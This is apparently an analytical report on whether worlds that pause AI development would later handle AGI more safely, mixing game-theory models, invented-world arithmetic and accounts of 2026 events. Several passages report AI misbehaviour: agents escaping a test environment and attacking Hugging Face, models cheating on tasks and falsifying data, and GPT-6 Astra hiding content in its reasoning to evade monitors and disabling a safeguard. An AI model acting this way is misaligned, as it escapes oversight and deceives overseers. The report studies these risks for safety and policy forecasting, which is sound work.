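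*AI pause will likely backfire*, a forum essay, warns that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause could lead to permanent tyranny. That would also be a catastrophe, but a comparison of how often worlds lose control of AGI would not include it, because people would have lost control to other people rather than to AGI.

Probably no one could impose a pause on the United States or China. Fithian thinks that outsiders could slow a determined superpower a lot, but that getting its agreement would be much easier. The MIRI draft combines the two approaches by having the two leading powers agree with each other and then pressure everyone else. Such a pause would be good evidence about how Washington and Beijing get along, but much weaker evidence about the other 190 or so governments, some of which may be able to build AGI by the time the pause ends.

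Agreement can also follow a disaster. Holliday expects that if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure, policymakers might quickly change their minds about which options are reasonable. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a forum essay from March 2026, also argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Governments might then agree to a pause they would never have accepted in calm times. Such an agreement would be weaker evidence of their capacity, but still some evidence, because governments need more than fear to settle who inspects what.

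Some delays would need very little competence. The forum post *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* suggests that humanity may not have to "wake up" to the danger at all. Many kinds of industrial progress have become harder and more expensive, and chipmaking is a rare exception. If chipmaking followed the usual pattern, the world would gain time without anyone planning it. Voters may also cause delay by opposing data centres. According to Krueger, 40 of 41 US ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in the November 2026 midterms. He reads this as support for a pause on AI itself, but the complaints included electricity bills. Blocking data centres for that reason would not show that a country can negotiate with China.

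### Ten years later

Governments that have plenty of capacity when they agree to a pause might lose it before they build AGI. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and inspections meant to lengthen the time it would need to make a bomb if it decided to cheat. The United States left the deal three years later. *AI breakout time*, a forum post that proposes a similar design for AI, blames the collapse on international and domestic political pressure and says the design was largely not at fault. That supports the design, but it also suggests that a change in politics can end even a well-made agreement.

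Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in Mint that leaders would have good reason to keep a pause going, because they would be playing the same game over and over. Take the version of the table with a 5 in it, and suppose each year of mutual pausing is worth 4 to each country. A government that cheats gets 5 in the first year, after which both countries race and get 2 a year. Over ten years it gets 23, compared with 40 if both countries had continued to pause. But the three authors concede that policymakers may lack the patience to sustain cooperation. A president who will leave office in a year, for example, may care only that 5 is more than 4. There may also be no later rounds in which to punish a government that secretly builds superintelligence.

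Inspections would also get harder over time. If the ban on research failed completely and algorithms kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, after ten years a developer would need only about 1/59,000 of the original computing power to reach the same level of AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* explains that even without better algorithms, growth in computing power would shorten the time a secret project needs to surpass the best AI that existed when the pause began. Governments would therefore have to keep improving verification to stay as safe as they were in the first year. The MIRI team foresees that leaders who suspect a secret project would have to choose between keeping the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

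Institutions can also grow stronger with use. After ten years, a country would have experienced inspectors, a record of settled disputes and officials whose careers depend on the agreement. So an agreement that still works in its tenth year is better evidence than a newly signed one that governments will still be cooperating when AGI arrives. Knowing only that they signed is not enough to assume they will be.

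### Does one pause make the next easier?

People on AI risk forums have argued for years about whether coordinating against AGI gets easier or harder with time. Some expect it to get harder because computing power becomes cheaper, which lets more groups build AGI, and a single holdout may be enough to ruin an agreement. Governments may also want AI more as it becomes more impressive. Others think coordination will get easier because the danger will become common knowledge and because surveillance and computer security will improve. They add that "let's wait until we have solved this problem" is more persuasive once researchers can say exactly what the problem is.

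Events since then support both sides. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. But investors have committed far more money to going fast. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, another forum post, argues that the cost of stopping is growing exponentially and that within a few years a halt may be politically impossible, however great the danger.

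An early pause could make later ones easier. The same post favours stopping hardware production partly because it would create the means to verify later agreements, including agreements with China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a simple temporary pause within the United States and then moves to more difficult measures. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes a scheme in which all frontier developers stop certain work each time one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. Companies could practise pausing on an even smaller scale. Amodei has committed Anthropic to a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that waiting periods of this length would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two weeks, but he also values them as practice.

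The opposing view is that governments may be able to muster the political will for a pause only once. If they pause early, when AI is too weak to help much with safety research, they may achieve little and find it harder to persuade anyone to stop again. This seems a more serious problem for a short pause than for a ten-year one. Even if the research went badly, a ten-year pause would leave a register of chips and a trained inspectorate, which would help a government that restarted development, saw something alarming and wanted to stop again.

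Governments might also find it too easy to keep extending a pause. Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that the longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump in AI capabilities people will expect when it ends, so they may keep renewing it. Some of the worlds with the most capacity would then never build AGI, so they would not count toward the conditional risk.

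## What does shared fear of AI say about later risk?

Even governments that are good at making agreements will agree to a long pause only if they want one. A pause could mean giving up economic growth, new medicines and perhaps a military lead, and leaders who consider AI no more dangerous than other software won't accept those losses. Worlds that pause should therefore be more worried about AI, on average, than worlds that don't. It is less clear whether worried worlds also handle AGI better. The evidence is a game-theory model of why states would pause, some arithmetic based on it, and the events of 2026, when several AI companies became alarmed enough to slow down.

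### How worried do governments have to be?

The model comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

In a model of two states competing to build superintelligence, each chooses to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 (both states benefit equally) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). If either state loses control of its system, both get −C. A state that wins by racing loses control 15% of the time, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that wins after pausing never does. Racing against a rival that pauses makes a state more likely to win.

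The expected payoff for each state is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the chance that the state keeps control of its own system if it wins, and r is the same chance for its rival. Each is 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses. The table applies the formula to two evenly matched states when the winner takes everything and neither state has much doubt that superintelligence can be built.

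| Payoff to one state if | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| it races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| it pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

If losing control is only as bad as winning is good (C = 1), each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. At C = 3, each state does best by copying the other, so they pause if they trust each other and race if they don't. At C = 10, pausing is better even if the rival races. The best strategy changes from racing to copying at C = 1.6, and from copying to pausing at C = 8.9.

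The lower threshold is the condition for a mutual moratorium to serve a state's own interest. If its rival is pausing, a state does at least as well by pausing too when:

C ≥ W × q × (1 − e^(−B)) ÷ (1 − s) − 1

In this formula, s is 0.85, q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and B measures how much speed a state gains by racing. The moratorium is stable only if the condition holds for both states.

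The state that is behind has a larger q, so it must be more worried before it will join a mutual pause. If the leader would win 73% of the time when both states make the same choice, the leader will join once C reaches 0.4, but the weaker state will join only once C reaches 2.8. A pause between unequal rivals is therefore better evidence of fear in the weaker state than in the leader.

A pause can also have causes other than fear of AI. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, making it less disastrous to lose the race, two evenly matched states need only half as much worry about AI to pause (C = 0.8). Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty has about the same effect, since a race is less attractive when nobody is sure it can be won. Some worlds may pause because the rivals fear each other less, or because their leaders doubt that superintelligence is coming, and neither reason would make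 anyone more careful with AGI later.

Conversely, very worried people may oppose a pause. Amodei (2026) opposes one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the model's terms, his C is high, but his fear of authoritarian states makes his W high too.

The model explains which states would pause, but not how safe they would be afterwards, because it assumes that a state which pauses and then builds superintelligence never loses control of it. Whether that is true is the subject of this report. The model also treats the cost, C, as a fact that both states know. In reality, as the paper acknowledges, governments act on their perception of the cost, which can be wrong.

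### Alarm in 2026

Worry about AI produced some short pauses in 2026, but nobody has seen it produce a long one. That summer, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe.

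OpenAI had already paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Employees of the frontier companies had urged a similar course in Pacing the Frontier, their July letter to the US government.

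Amodei's September essay proposed slowing down without halting. He wanted outside evaluators at every frontier company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models later that month.

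On 30 November both companies went further. Amodei's second essay announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, moving it to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise as their safeguards improved. In their statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

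These events support the view that worry leads to useful work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers moved from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. The company continued smaller experiments, but Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage when it stopped training in September, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited this disadvantage as a reason for common standards. People who accept delays and move staff to safety before AGI exists would probably also be more careful when building it.

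But it is hard for outsiders to tell how much the companies gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had also told investors about a delay in October, before it listed its shares, and it released new models in November as usual. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to give evaluators employee-level access, but thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that evaluators are getting less, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

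Governments moved much less. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen two months later, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Donald Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips.

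So alarm changed what companies did within months, but no state agreed to stop. One likely reason is that OpenAI had watched its own agents escape, whereas the two presidents had only read or heard about it. A company can also delay one training run without anyone's permission, but a long pause needs a rival's consent. In the model, the country that is behind is harder to persuade, yet in Shenzhen Xi asked for coordination and Trump refused binding rules. China may be more worried than the model implies. Or Xi may have asked only because a country gives up little by calling for coordination, especially if it wants fewer restrictions on its access to chips.

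### Worried about what?

Worry is accurate if people are roughly right about how likely a loss of control is, how it would happen and what would prevent it. Leaders with inaccurate worries might sign the same treaty as leaders with accurate ones, but act very differently from them when it ends.

Two worlds could pause in the same year for different reasons. Leaders in the first have studied how AI agents got out of their test environments and hid what they were doing, while leaders in the second are afraid that a machine will start a war. Both worlds stop training new models and restart ten years later. The first then checks whether its new systems behave differently when there are no signs that they are being monitored. The second requires an officer to approve every missile launch, which is sensible but wouldn't stop a system from copying itself out of a laboratory.

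The second world's priority has come up in real diplomacy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Trump and Xi had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, although neither government put this in a written statement. Martin's account of why the public became alarmed in 2026 also mixes different dangers, including attempts to use Anthropic's models for bioweapons research and the attack on Hugging Face. A filter that keeps a model from helping terrorists does little about a system that pursues its own aims.

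An example with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the risk of losing control is 40% in worlds whose leaders are not worried about AI, worry about loss of control halves that risk, and worry about anything else leaves it unchanged. Suppose also that leaders are worried in 80% of the worlds that pause and 20% of the rest, and that the pause itself has no effect on the risk.

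| Share of worried worlds that worry about loss of control | Risk in pausing worlds | Risk in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 28% | 37% |
| A quarter | 36% | 39% |

The gap shrinks from nine percentage points to three, although pausing worlds are equally worried in both rows.

If leaders in some worlds pause because they greatly overestimate the danger of AGI, those worlds may have a low conditional risk, since AGI is less dangerous than people there think and they treat it carefully anyway. Their mistake would still reduce growth and delay cures. Accurate worry, however, may be a response to evidence that alignment is hard, which would raise the risk in pausing worlds.

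People can also be right about the danger without knowing what to do about it. After Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November on losing control to superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A ban could keep a world safe while it lasted. But unless researchers used that time to study existing systems, they would understand the problem no better when the ban ended.

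Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little about alignment, because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious extent. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers the models of 2026 far more informative, and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, worlds that became frightened early and paused at once may have learned less than worlds that paused later.

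Developers who worry about AI might also restart development too early after a pause if they are too confident that they can make AI safe. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it can be, or why he would find out in time if it couldn't.

### Leaders and voters

Polls suggest that much of the American public is worried about AI. In polls cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 43% of respondents in 2023 were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, and 64% of Americans later said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The paper takes these polls and government actions such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks as signs that a moratorium is becoming more plausible.

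In the model, though, each state is a single actor with a single value of C. The paper acknowledges that real policy results from contests within countries, including elections, which can reward short-term decisions over a nation's long-term interest. By late 2026 most Americans wanted superintelligence held back until it was safe, but their president was still promising not to stifle it. A pause depends on how worried the people who can sign the agreement are, and voters can affect that only by replacing or frightening those people.

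Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave their leaders a strong reason not to slow down even if they sincerely thought they should. Worried executives may therefore want a law that binds their competitors as well. Amodei asks for such a law in his second essay, and OpenAI asks for common standards, though it does not explain what role the government would play.

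Worry among officials and developers is better evidence than worry among voters of how carefully a world would restart AGI development, because officials and developers decide which tests a new system must pass. Voters can't easily judge whether those tests are any good, but they can punish a government that abandons a popular agreement, and their worry may outlast any particular president. Their worry is therefore better evidence of whether the pause will last. If a world paused only because voters demanded it, its officials might obey the letter of the agreement and do little to prepare for its end.

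### Ten quiet years

Worry may fade during a pause because the pause is working. If nobody trains more powerful models, there should be fewer frightening incidents, and people who were at school during the last one will eventually run ministries and laboratories.

The two thresholds in the model give a rough idea of how far worry could fall before a pause ended. Two evenly matched states that distrust each other may keep racing until C passes 8.9, but once both have paused, neither gains by racing as long as C stays above 1.6. Suppose a disaster raises the perceived cost to 10, the states pause, and the figure then falls by 10% a year. The pause would remain in both states' interest until the eighteenth year, when their leaders would be less than a sixth as worried as the people who signed the agreement. (The model treats the race as a single decision and was not designed to cover decades,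 so the dates are only illustrative.)

If the pause then broke down, AGI would be built by governments that had started racing again because they were no longer afraid. That could be as dangerous as never having paused, or more dangerous if computing power had grown in the meantime. An authorised restart is more encouraging, but the parties might approve it because nobody remembered why the main problems had seemed serious, rather than because researchers had solved them.

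Laws and institutions can preserve some caution after the fear has gone. Amodei wants developers to assess the risks before every training run and before release, and to report serious incidents publicly. Under such a law, an official who had never been frightened by AI would still have to read the assessment and could refuse to let the training begin. But she would need to understand the assessment, which would depend on whether anyone had kept studying AI systems during the quiet years.

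## Do worlds that pause face a harder alignment problem?

Even careful officials can lose control of AGI if alignment is hard enough. Worlds that pause may face a harder alignment problem than average, because governments are more likely to stop when AI systems misbehave, and a pause is more likely to last when nobody can show how to proceed safely. But people can study a danger they can see, and people in the worlds with the hardest problem may never see a reason to pause. Most of the evidence consists of arguments and invented figures, though some comes from tests of AI models in 2026.

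### Pauses that start with misbehaviour

In the original 1,000 invented worlds, governments were twice as likely to pause if alignment was hard. Real governments can't directly observe how hard alignment is, so they would have to react to something visible, such as AI agents breaking out of a test environment.

An incident like that shows that the developers' methods failed, but better methods may be easy to find. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, gives an example in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. Companies train models on coding tasks, some of which are impossible to solve in the intended way, so a model earns a reward only if it cheats. The companies look for such tasks and repair or remove them, but he says that this isn't their highest priority while they are racing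 each other. If a model learned to break out because of bad training data, a pause that follows is stronger evidence that its developers rushed than that alignment is hard.

The number of incidents also depends on how widely people use AI. More agents will misbehave in a world that runs a million of them than in one that runs a thousand, even if the agents are identical. So if misbehaviour started a pause, that should raise our estimate of how hard alignment is, but probably by less than a ratio of two would imply.

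### Ten years without a solution

The length of a pause is also evidence of how hard alignment is, if the parties have agreed to restart once researchers solve it. Suppose the problem is equally likely at the start to be easy, medium or hard. In each year of the pause, researchers have a 30% chance of solving an easy problem, a 10% chance of solving a medium one and a 1% chance of solving a hard one.

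The chance that they get through ten years without a solution is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, if the problem is easy, 34.9% if it is medium and 90.4% if it is hard. Since the three levels started out equally likely, we can apply Bayes' rule by dividing each of these figures by their sum. The updated probabilities are about 2% for easy, 27% for medium and 71% for hard.

| Years without a solution | Easy | Medium | Hard | Chance of a solution in the next year |
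|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 10% | 35% | 56% | 7% |
| 10 | 2% | 27% | 71% | 4% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 13% | 87% | 2% |

People in the tenth year of such a pause should expect a much longer wait than they did when it began. But averaged over every world that began a pause, the problem is as hard as it was on the first day. In the example, researchers find a solution within ten years in 57% of worlds, mostly those with easy or medium problems. Counting only pauses that lasted at least five years leaves out the worlds that solved the problem sooner, and 56% of the remaining worlds have a hard problem.

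The update also doesn't apply to a pause with a fixed term. Fithian and Holliday's planned pause would last ten years however the research went, so we would learn almost nothing about how hard alignment is from reaching the tenth year. If the governments then renewed the pause because researchers still had no solution, the renewal would be evidence that alignment is harder.

Even an indefinite pause may continue for reasons unrelated to alignment. Voters may be used to a world without AGI, or a country that was behind when the pause began may prefer to keep things as they are. Suppose that, at every level of difficulty, politics would keep the pause going for ten years in half of worlds even if researchers had solved alignment. Someone who knows only that the pause has reached its tenth year should then put the chance that alignment is hard at 44% rather than 71%.

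Slow research has a similar effect. Research may be slow during a pause because researchers have little money or only old, weak models to study. If ten years of pause produce as much progress as two well-supplied years, the chance of a hard problem is 43%. If politics also blocks restarts in half of all worlds, the chance falls to 38%, just above the initial 33%.

Kokotajlo thinks a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each as good as a human and thinking 100 times as fast, could solve it in a few years. If he is right, we should expect ten years of human-only research to end without a solution, and that result would be weak evidence about whether AI researchers would succeed. A forecaster should therefore ask how much good research took place during a pause, and what kind, before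 drawing conclusions from its length.

### Worlds that see no reason to pause

Some failures may give no warning. Kokotajlo describes an AI that is smart enough to understand its situation and has ended up with the wrong goals. It may realise that its developers would correct it if they knew, and so behave well until it no longer needs to. Developers normally improve a system by finding and fixing errors, but here they would find nothing to fix until it was too late, and their government would have no incident to react to.

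The forum post *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* argues more generally that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release an AI while it has a problem they understand, but may well release one whose only remaining problems are obscure. Progress on the problems they understand can therefore bring AGI forward and leave less time for the others. During a pause, researchers might fix every failure that had frightened the public and so remove the public's reason for waiting.

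Difficulty and visibility combine in four ways:

| | Danger visible early | Danger hidden until late |
|---|---|---|
| **Tractable problem** | Some worlds pause, and researchers may fix the failures within a few years | Few worlds pause, but ordinary care may be enough to keep control |
| **Hard problem** | Worlds are most likely to pause, and the pause may last for decades | Few worlds pause, and developers may build AGI that only seems safe |

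In most worlds that pause, the danger is visible. Whether they face a harder alignment problem than other worlds depends on how often hard problems stay hidden.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 worlds, half have a hard alignment problem and half have a tractable one. Governments pause in 20% of the hard worlds where the danger is visible, 10% of the tractable worlds where it is visible, and none of the worlds where it is hidden. Pausing has no effect on risk. In tractable worlds, the risk of losing control is 10% if the danger is visible and 30% if it is hidden. In hard worlds, the risk is 50% if the danger is visible and 90% if it is hidden. The danger stays hidden in 40% of the tractable worlds, and the table varies how often it stays hidden in the hard ones.

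| | Hidden in 40% of hard worlds | Hidden in 80% of hard worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing worlds with a hard problem | 67% | 40% |
| Other worlds with a hard problem | 48% | 51% |
| Risk in pausing worlds | 37% | 26% |
| Risk in other worlds | 43% | 51% |

In the left-hand column, worlds that pause are more likely to have a hard alignment problem but less likely to lose control of AGI. The danger is visible in all of the worlds that pause but hidden in many of the others.

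This result relies on the assumption that seeing a danger makes it much easier to avoid. If visibility made no difference, and the risk were 20% for tractable problems and 70% for hard ones, the pausing worlds in the left-hand column would lose control 53% of the time and the others 44%. People may disagree about whether pausing worlds are safer because they disagree about how much it helps to see a failure coming.

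Several commenters on the forum post doubt that leaders would stop even for a danger they could see. One points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders often ignore visible dangers, then seeing a danger will rarely be enough to make them pause, and we can infer more about the leaders from the pauses that do happen.

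Governments could also pause because they found the arguments convincing, without having seen any failure. The MIRI team doesn't want to wait for AI systems to misbehave. Some worlds in the hidden column might therefore pause, though persuading a government to give up a valuable technology is probably harder without an incident to point to.

Most worlds would probably have both visible and hidden problems. A commenter on the post thinks work on visible problems often makes the hidden ones worse. His main example is training a model on human ratings of its answers. The post also describes a counterargument, which it credits to alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that solving the visible problems of current models can build the skills researchers need for the hidden ones. If Christiano is right, a pause that starts with a visible failure could help with dangers nobody had noticed when the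 pause began.

Hidden errors can also shorten a pause. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) separates two ways AI systems could fail at alignment research, even if they aren't trying to sabotage it. They may find no solution, so everyone knows the problem is still open. Or they may produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A pause continues in the first case but may end in the second. People twenty years into a pause probably have a hard problem, but they at least know they haven't solved it.

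Kokotajlo says that people at MIRI expect something like the second case. As he understands their view, decision-makers would approve AI designs that only seemed aligned, and would do so before anyone had the honest, expert-level AIs his own plan relies on to do research. He thinks such AIs are achievable with a couple of years, a huge investment and permission to go slowly.

### Ten failures, mitigated by machine

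Experiments on current models give some information about how hard alignment is. The most encouraging recent result comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In that study, AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and cheating on tasks.

For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and submitted its code to a monitor, which checked for cheating. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agents shared what they had learned and tried again. The researchers kept back an additional test, which the agents never saw, to check whether the improvement was real.

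Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. The best methods also worked on the hidden test and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours training an early version of Opus 4.8. This training closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

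The agents also did better than 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human proposals. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage. Their best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and they could test and revise their ideas while the humans could not. Chen and colleagues note that each of the agents' results is the best of about 150 attempts, so some of the advantage is luck.

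If alignment consists mostly of problems like these ten, it may be fairly tractable, and agents that cost about $4 an hour could do much of the work. But somebody had already named each problem and built tests for it. The researchers acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards if a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks. And the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

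### A model that is harder to read

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives more reason for concern, although by most measures it behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with each model. A monitoring system flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra, such as disabling a safeguard without permission, and 73 by Sol.

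But OpenAI also found that Astra's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, was a worse guide to its behaviour than Sol's. In tests where nobody asked Astra to hide anything, a second model that read only this reasoning judged Astra's behaviour correctly less often than Sol's. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less and left out evidence the second model needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at greater length.

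Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. In one test, OpenAI asked it to name an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and it then gave the correct answer. Astra followed many such instructions 60.9% of the time for passages of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

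Such control could help a model hide bad intentions, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cautions that the evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal the reasoning for a difficult task inside innocent-looking text. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage in secret, a specialised monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning caught nearly every attempt.

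A model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment when the model is harder to read. Apollo Research tested Astra for OpenAI and found that the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo did not consider the low rate substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned, because Astra often recognises tests and the evaluation lasted only three days.

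Developers' choices may make later models even harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's "looped" design, which they fear other companies will copy and extend until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly sure that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over what it writes. Kokotajlo is concerned about later models. One that reasoned without words might be, say, five times as efficient, so a developer who insisted on readable reasoning would be at a large disadvantage in a race. The difficulty of alignment therefore depends partly on what people choose to build. If the main powers pause while models still reason in English and agree to keep it that way, they may face an easier problem than if they paused five years later.

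### Today's models and AGI

To learn about AGI from these results, we have to compare how likely each would be if AGI were hard to align and if it were not. Agents could probably improve scores on known failures in either case. Suppose they had a 90% chance of success if alignment is tractable and an 80% chance if it is hard. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that alignment is hard should then lower that only to 47%. The change in Astra's reasoning is similarly ambiguous, since it might be an early sign of AI that conceals its goals or a reversible side effect of greater skill.

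AGI may also differ from current models in ways that matter for both results. It could be better at recognising tests, and it would work on tasks that last for weeks, in which some failures might appear only after many days. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, so testing one agent may reveal little about an AGI made up of thousands of agents.

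Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which new failures the next generation of AI will have, using earlier generations to check its predictions. If the predictions kept coming true, that would be much better evidence about AGI than high scores on known problems. During a pause, though, researchers would have no new generation to check the predictions against.

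## What does it reveal that AGI was built after a pause?

A world that agrees to a long pause may later lift it by agreement, see it break down, or never build AGI. News that AGI has been built rules out only the last of these, so how worrying it is depends on whether pauses tend to be lifted or to break down. The evidence on that is thin and consists of a game-theory model, a scenario that forecasters wrote as a recommendation, and the history of moratoriums on other technologies.

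### Restart, breakdown or neither

Suppose that 100 worlds agree on a long pause. In 40 of them, work on AGI restarts by agreement, in 35 the pause breaks down, and in 25 AGI is never built. The risk of losing control is 10% after an agreed restart and 60% after a breakdown, when rivals are racing again and may be hiding their work. All these figures are invented.

On average, 4 of the worlds that restart and 21 of those that break down lose control of AGI. These 25 worlds are 33% of the 75 that build AGI, but only 25% of all the worlds that pause. Learning that AGI had been built would therefore raise someone's estimate of the risk from 25% to 33%. Then learning how the pause had ended would change the estimate much more, to either 10% or 60%.

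Whether pausing worlds are safer than others depends on how their pauses end. With these figures, their conditional risk is 10% plus half the share of AGI arrivals that follow a breakdown. In the original 1,000 invented worlds, those without a pause lost control 44% of the time. Pausing worlds have a lower risk than that if less than 68% of their AGI arrivals follow a breakdown, and in this example 47% do.

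News of AGI also changes what we should think about a world's governments. Suppose half of the 100 pausing worlds have strong coordination and half have weak coordination, and that the strong ones are better at keeping an agreement going:

| | Strong coordination | Weak coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Restart by agreement | 25 | 15 |
| Break down | 5 | 30 |
| Never build AGI | 20 | 5 |
| Lose control, on average | 5.5 | 19.5 |
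| Risk if they build AGI | 18% | 43% |
| Risk across all 50 worlds | 11% | 39% |

Strongly coordinated worlds make up 50% of the worlds that pause but only 40% of those that pause and then build AGI. A pause is therefore less reassuring once we learn that AGI was built after it. Learning that AGI was built has no similar effect for worlds that never paused, if nearly all of them build it whatever their governments are like.

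If the most capable worlds never build AGI, the conditional figure understates how well pausing worlds do. Suppose the 25 worlds without AGI had agreed to build it, and were capable enough that their risk of losing control was only 4%. One more world would have lost control, and the risk across all 100 would have been 26%, compared with 33% among the 75 that did build it.

But a world may also keep pausing because its researchers can see that they are nowhere near a solution. If the same 25 worlds had faced an 80% risk, building AGI would have added 20 catastrophes and raised the figure to 45%. The conditional risk would then make pausing worlds look better at handling AGI than they were. Both kinds of world probably exist, since maintaining a pause for a century takes capable governments and a problem persistent enough to make them want to.

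The date AGI was built is a clue to how the pause ended. If a treaty fixed a pause of ten years and AGI appeared in the fourth, somebody probably cheated. If it appeared in the twelfth, the governments may have restarted deliberately, or the treaty may have lapsed because they couldn't agree on how to renew it. Even governments that decided jointly to restart would face far more than a 10% risk of losing control if they relied on convincing but mistaken alignment research.

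### How long before cheating pays?

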